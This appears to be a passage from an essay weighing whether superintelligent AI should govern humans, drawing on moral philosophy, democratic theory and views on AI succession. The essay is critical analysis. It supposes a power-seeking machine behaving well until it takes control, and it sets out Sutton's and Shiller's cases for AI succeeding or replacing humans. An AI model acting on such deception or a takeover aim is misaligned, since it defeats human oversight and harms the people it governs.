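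Slowing development would give people time to build better checks, but a model that arrived two years later would still think many times faster than the committee supervising it. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, addresses speed more directly by proposing hard limits on the computing power that companies use to run AI as well as to train it, partly so that AI can't operate too quickly.

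### Minds made for small groups

People could keep control and still use it badly. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that human moral psychology is too narrow for modern technology. Our ancestors lived in small groups and could help or harm only those nearby, so people care most about their family, friends and the near future. They feel much less responsible for harm they fail to prevent than for harm they cause, and less responsible still when millions of others share the blame.

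People are also bad at responding to numbers. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

These weaknesses mattered less when nobody could do much damage. Persson and Savulescu point out that harming people is easier than helping them, and that technology widens the gap. Suppose one person in a million would use a weapon that could kill everyone. If a thousand people have access to it, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about 0.1 percent, but if ten million do, somebody almost certainly would.

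Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu want to improve humans rather than replace them. They call for research into drugs and genetic changes that would make people more altruistic and fair, alongside ordinary moral education, though they admit that suitable treatments hardly exist. The closest they came to machine rule was a 2012 thought experiment about a "God Machine", a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and changes a person's mind only when that person is about to do something terrible, such as commit murder. People make all their other decisions themselves.

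Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell defend a different remedy in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that evolution left human morality flexible, and that good institutions can extend people's concern far beyond their own group. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although much of the benefit would go to people not yet born.

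Institutions can also make groups more reliable than their members. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet analyzed majority votes between a right and a wrong answer. If each of 101 voters has a 60 percent chance of being right, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time. Voting therefore corrects scattered errors but makes shared ones worse. The biases that Persson and Savulescu describe are shared, so voting alone won't remove them. Treaties, constitutions and independent courts sometimes can, because they hold people to decisions they made when they were thinking further ahead. These institutions don't always work, and governments have found climate change much harder to deal with than the ozone layer.

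Amodei raised a similar worry in a January 2026 essay. He doubted that society's systems "possess the maturity to wield" the power AI will bring, according to Quartz. He concluded that society needs better safeguards, which doesn't require putting machines in charge.

### What a machine would be trying to do

Showing that humans rule badly doesn't show that machines would rule better. No machine has governed a country, so nobody can compare their records.

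Speed would help a ruler in some ways. A fast machine could read every complaint from citizens, or plan the response to an epidemic within an hour of the first cases. But it would carry out a bad plan just as quickly. Persson and Savulescu made this point about people in 2008, warning that improving human intelligence without improving morality could bring new ways of killing sooner. Amodei applies the same reasoning to the Hugging Face attack, which did little damage. He thinks a more capable group of agents with equally bad aims could have caused a catastrophe.

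A machine's intelligence also doesn't guarantee that it will have good goals. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Some philosophers would disagree. Immanuel Kant, for example, thought that every rational being can recognise the moral law by reasoning. If he was correct, a superintelligence would know what is right, though it might still not act on it. Kant's moral law forbids treating people merely as means, so a machine that obeyed it would have a reason not to take over by force or deception.

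Many political questions are about which goals to have, and faster calculation doesn't answer them. Suppose a lower speed limit would save ten lives a year but add 20 million hours a year to drivers' trips. That is two million hours, or about 228 years, for each life saved. Someone who only added up time would reject the new limit. Others would say that taking a few minutes a day from each of a million drivers isn't comparable to taking a life. A machine could make the figures very accurate, but people would still disagree about what to do with them.

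A machine fit to rule would have to care about the people it ruled, treat their disagreements fairly and let them correct it. Its owners could measure its speed quickly, but they would have to infer its goals mostly from its behaviour, and a machine seeking power would have good reason to behave well until it succeeded. Ensuring that it has good goals is therefore a much bigger obstacle than making it fast. A slow government with decent aims can use fast machines as advisers, but people would have no comparable remedy if a fast ruler's aims were bad.

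### Why knowing best is not enough

Even if a machine had good goals and better judgement than any human, it wouldn't follow that it ought to rule. Philosophers have argued about whether those with the best judgement should rule since Plato's *Republic*, in which Socrates compares the state to a ship. The sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned to navigate, and they dismiss the one true navigator as a useless stargazer. Plato concluded that philosophers should govern.

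In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political theorist Michael Walzer answered that the passengers decide where the ship is going, and the navigator only has to get them there. Plato would have replied that his philosophers know the right destination too, because they have studied what is good. But even he didn't rely on knowledge alone. His rulers go through decades of training and testing and own almost nothing, so that they have no reason to exploit everyone else.

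Jason Brennan defends a modern version in *Against Democracy* (2016). He thinks citizens have a right to competent government, much as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. Because many voters know very little about politics, he suggests experimenting with "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable. For example, people who pass a test might get extra votes. Or a government could let everyone vote, test what they know, and calculate how the same public would have voted if better informed. AI could help with that calculation, but the preferences would still come from people.

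David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) contains the standard objection to rule by experts: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but he denies that their knowledge gives them authority, which he thinks requires a justification that all reasonable people could accept. Reasonable people disagree about who is wise. A group chosen for its knowledge may also have biases that no test would detect. That worry applies to AI too, since a few companies train the leading models on similar data.

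Brennan replies that his principle is only that incompetent people shouldn't force their decisions on others, not that experts should be bosses. This is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't support a machine's claim to rule, because showing that one candidate is unfit doesn't show that another has the right to rule.

Estlund's objection seems to hold even when the gap in ability is enormous. Parents can make decisions for toddlers without their consent because a toddler can't yet manage alone, and this authority ends when the child grows up. Courts appoint guardians for adults who have lost the ability to run their own lives. In both cases, the availability of someone cleverer isn't enough to justify the authority. A superintelligence might be further ahead of adults than adults are of toddlers, but adults who could run their own lives before it appeared could still do so afterward.

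History is another reason for caution. John Stuart Mill, a prominent defender of liberty, worked for the East India Company for 35 years and wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement. European empires often justified themselves by declaring their subjects unfit for self-rule, and those who made this judgement usually profited from it. A company that sold an AI ruler, or an AI that wanted the job, would have the same conflict of interest in judging whether humans are fit to rule.

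In "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher applied Estlund's reasoning to algocracy, or rule by algorithm. Suppose a program decides who gets disability benefits and makes fewer mistakes than human officials, but nobody can follow its reasoning. If it rejects a woman's claim, neither she nor the official she complains to can tell whether it made a mistake. Danaher argued that such a system lacks legitimacy even if its results are good, because people can't understand the decisions or take part in them. He doubted that limiting these systems or helping people understand them would fully solve the problem.

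Most people don't understand their central bank's economic models either. But economists outside the bank do, and they can say publicly that the bank is wrong. Danaher's objection would be much weaker if people had AI systems they trusted to do the same for them.

### People who welcome successors

Some writers would accept machine rule without claiming that machines have a right to it. They think of advanced AI as humanity's descendants, and parents are usually happy when their children outdo them. The roboticist Hans Moravec called such machines "mind children" in his 1988 book of that name. He argued that people already pass on much more through culture than through their genes, and that robots could inherit human culture and take it further. Moravec expected robot industry to support the remaining humans in a comfortable retirement, and he hoped some people could transfer their minds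 into machines.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, makes a similar case. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he urged people to prepare for AI to succeed them and not to resist it. He argued in a 2025 interview that succession is inevitable because humanity has no single authority that could agree on a different course, researchers will eventually understand intelligence, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He also thinks people should be proud of succession, because life has so far copied itself without understanding how it works, and designed minds would begin a new stage in the history of the universe.

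The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017) that if humans could create artificial beings with much better lives than their own, they should arrange for human extinction so that the planet's resources could support those beings.

These arguments depend on what the machines would be like. Shiller's argument works only if the machines have experiences, because a life that nobody experiences isn't good for anyone. If there is a 10 percent chance that they do, their lives would have to contain more than ten times as much good as the human lives they replaced to increase expected welfare. Moravec's comparison of machines to children also assumes that machines would inherit what people value as well as what they know. People might feel differently about successors that had inherited only their knowledge.

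Sutton's argument for inevitability is mainly a prediction. It could turn out to be right, but people wouldn't have to welcome the outcome just because they couldn't prevent it. His first premise is less secure than he suggests, since countries without a common government have agreed to limit some technologies, including ozone-destroying chemicals and nuclear tests. Even if people should be glad to have successors one day, they don't have to obey them now, just as parents can leave everything to their children without taking orders from them in the meantime.

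### The case for human self-government

Despite his views on empire, Mill also wrote one of the best arguments that can be applied against a kind and competent machine ruler. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he imagined a wise, well-informed despot who always meant well. Mill thought that even this ruler would harm his subjects, because people who never make important decisions become passive and lose interest in anything beyond their private lives. If he was right, some of the value of self-government comes from taking part in it, and no ruler can supply that, however good its decisions. People who just want safety and good hospitals may not find this convincing, and might reasonably prefer an excellent ruler to a bad elected one.

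They would also have to consider what happens if the excellent ruler changes or turns out to be worse than it seemed. Voters can usually remove a bad government at the next election, but people who had handed power to a superintelligence might never be able to take it back. Aguirre, a physicist, doesn't rule out that people might one day choose to create wise and powerful machines that are no longer their tools. But he thinks humanity as a whole should make such an irreversible decision, and only once it knows how to do so safely. He objects to companies and governments making it by default as they race each other.

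Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took a similar position on 22 November 2026, two days after the announcement of the Riemann proof. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", he wrote in a post quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He therefore accepts that humans would be unable to rule such a machine, but denies that they should let it rule. In a second post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he added that "this path is not inevitable".

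Wang didn't explain how to avoid it. The statistician Will Fithian, who reanalysed METR's time horizons, noted that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. According to Common Dreams, Fithian proposes that companies immediately stop training new frontier models and that the US negotiate an agreement with China. He wants democratic government, not the AI industry, to set the agenda. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejected Wang's premise. She thinks that superintelligence isn't coming and that the real danger is the people who control the software.

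Her objection shows that refusing to hand power to machines doesn't settle which humans should have it. Mill's and Estlund's arguments against a machine ruling by itself would apply equally to a few executives ruling with an obedient superintelligence.

Keeping machines out of power could also do harm if it delayed the benefits of AI. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and other people would die while society decided what to do. But this is mostly a reason to build AI that is good at medicine. Aguirre argues that AI tools under human control could speed up medical research without the combination of independence, breadth and superhuman ability that worries him. They might take longer than a superintelligence to find some cures, and nobody knows how much longer.
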